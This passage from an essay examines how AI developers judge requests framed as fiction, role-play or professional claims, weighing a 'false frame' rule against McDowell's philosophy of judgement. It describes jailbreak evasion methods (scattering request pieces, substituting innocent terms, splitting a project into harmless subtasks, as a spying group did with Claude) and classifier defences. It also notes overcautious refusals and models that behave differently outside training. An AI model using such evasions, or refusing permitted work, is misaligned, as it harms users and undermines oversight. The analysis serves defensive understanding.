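Developers can also give this judgement to a separate model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, include one classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway. The user has not asked the second classifier to play a swindler or finish a story, so a frame has less chance to change its task. In a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, aimed mainly at weapons information, 86 per cent succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent.

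Judging the answer reduces the need to know the context but does not eliminate it. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer prompt, or have the model replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so that the answer looked harmless without the question. Anthropic therefore used a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation in a 2026 version of the system.

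### The rule of the false frame

A developer might try to distinguish good frames from bad ones by asking only whether the text would do the same harm if the frame were false. If it would, the frame should make no difference, and the model does not have to find out whether the user is telling the truth.

The rule works well for usable instructions inside a story. A complete scam message would work just as well if the supposed novelist were a swindler, so the model should leave it out of the chapter. The same applies to hypotheticals and role-play. The rule also permits much that cautious models handle badly. A fantasy queen's scheming, for example, would harm nobody even if the person who asked for it were not an author.

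The nurse's question is harder. If her claim is false, it follows only that she is not a nurse. She might be a worried parent, a student, or someone planning to take the pills, and the same figures could help some of these people and do terrible harm to others. The rule is based on the assumption that the harm lies in the text, but here it depends on who reads it.

Applied strictly, the rule also denies help to honest specialists. A sample scam message written for a bank's training course would work on a real pensioner if the trainer were lying, so the model would have to refuse every trainer. Anthropic's exercise of imagining everyone who might send the same request handles this better because the model considers how many of them are lying. It weighs the benefit to honest senders against the harm done by dishonest ones, much as an agent unsure whether its target is real should weigh finishing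 an exercise against attacking a real company.

The false-frame rule is based only on the harm a liar could do. That makes sense for weapons capable of mass killing, where the harm is so large that even a tiny share of liars is a reason to refuse everyone. It works poorly for dosage figures printed on the packet, because the model's answer adds little to the harm a liar could do anyway. The share of liars is also hard to estimate, because more liars will make a claim once people know it works.

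The rule fails in the opposite direction when a user divides a harmful project into many small parts. Each technical task that the spying group gave Claude could have been harmless even if the stated purpose was false, so a model that applied the rule to each task would have approved them all, even though the tasks were harmful in combination. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI now tells its models not to get round a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. That instruction applies to a model that divides a task itself, but does not help one that receives a single piece from someone else. Catching such a user requires monitoring across conversations.

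The rule is therefore more useful for deciding when a frame needs checking than for deciding when to refuse. If the text would be harmless whoever received it, the model can write it whether or not the user is honest. If the text would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the decision depends partly on who is asking, and the model needs better evidence than the user's word. A hospital that builds an application on a model, for example, can provide that evidence by restricting the application to clinical staff and telling the model about the restriction.

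### McDowell on rules and perception

Each exception to the false-frame rule suggests an amendment, but the philosopher John McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no number of amendments would make such a rule complete. He starts from Aristotle's remark that generalisations about how to act hold only for the most part. However carefully someone writes down the principles that a good person lives by, cases will arise in which applying them mechanically is plainly wrong. This can happen even if the person hasn't changed her mind, because the principles never fully captured what she understood.

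McDowell argues that a person can act consistently and for reasons without following a rule, even an unstated one. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone learns to continue a series by adding 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and insists that he is going on as before. No stated formula rules this out, because he could misapply any formula in the same way. We rely on other people to continue as we do because we share responses and a way of life with them, not because a rule inside them guarantees it. If that is true of arithmetic, McDowell thinks, it is no objection to ethics that no set of rules fully captures good judgement.

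In McDowell's reading of akrasia, grasping the particular premise means seeing which fact matters. When a stranger in despair asks a simple medical question, a virtuous person notices his despair, and his question gives her no reason to answer it in the ordinary way. McDowell holds that her general idea of how to live shows in what she notices, and that she could not write it out beforehand as a universal premise.

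Part of this argument applies to language models. A developer's policy cannot list every story that contains a fraud that someone could carry out, and models learn mostly from examples, as McDowell's virtuous person learns from upbringing. OpenAI accepts a version of this point. It compares the Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation. It also does not expect explicit rules to capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

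But McDowell's virtuous person earns the trust of people who share her way of life and can see how she responds over many years. A company deploys a new model to millions of strangers at once, and its training may have taught it to respond as they would only in the cases someone tested. OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, as Wittgenstein's pupil does when he reaches 1,000. The sensitivity McDowell describes might be what a good model needs, but an outsider cannot tell from a few good answers whether the model has it.

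OpenAI argues for published rules largely because of this need for outside scrutiny. If the only instruction were "be helpful and safe", the public couldn't argue about which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. OpenAI wants rules clear enough that one person can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether it follows them. It has also published a set of test scenarios based on the Spec. Anthropic prefers judgement but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the most serious harms, because it considers rules easier to predict and check, and harder to argue a model out of.

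A standard can be useful to outsiders without capturing everything a good judge would see, so this reply does not refute McDowell. It does support using rules where a mistake would be catastrophic or frames are easy to fake, and leaving more to judgement where the most likely mistake is making a fictional villain dull. Even then, a novelist whose chapter the model refuses should be able to find out which rule it applied and argue that the rule does not cover her chapter.
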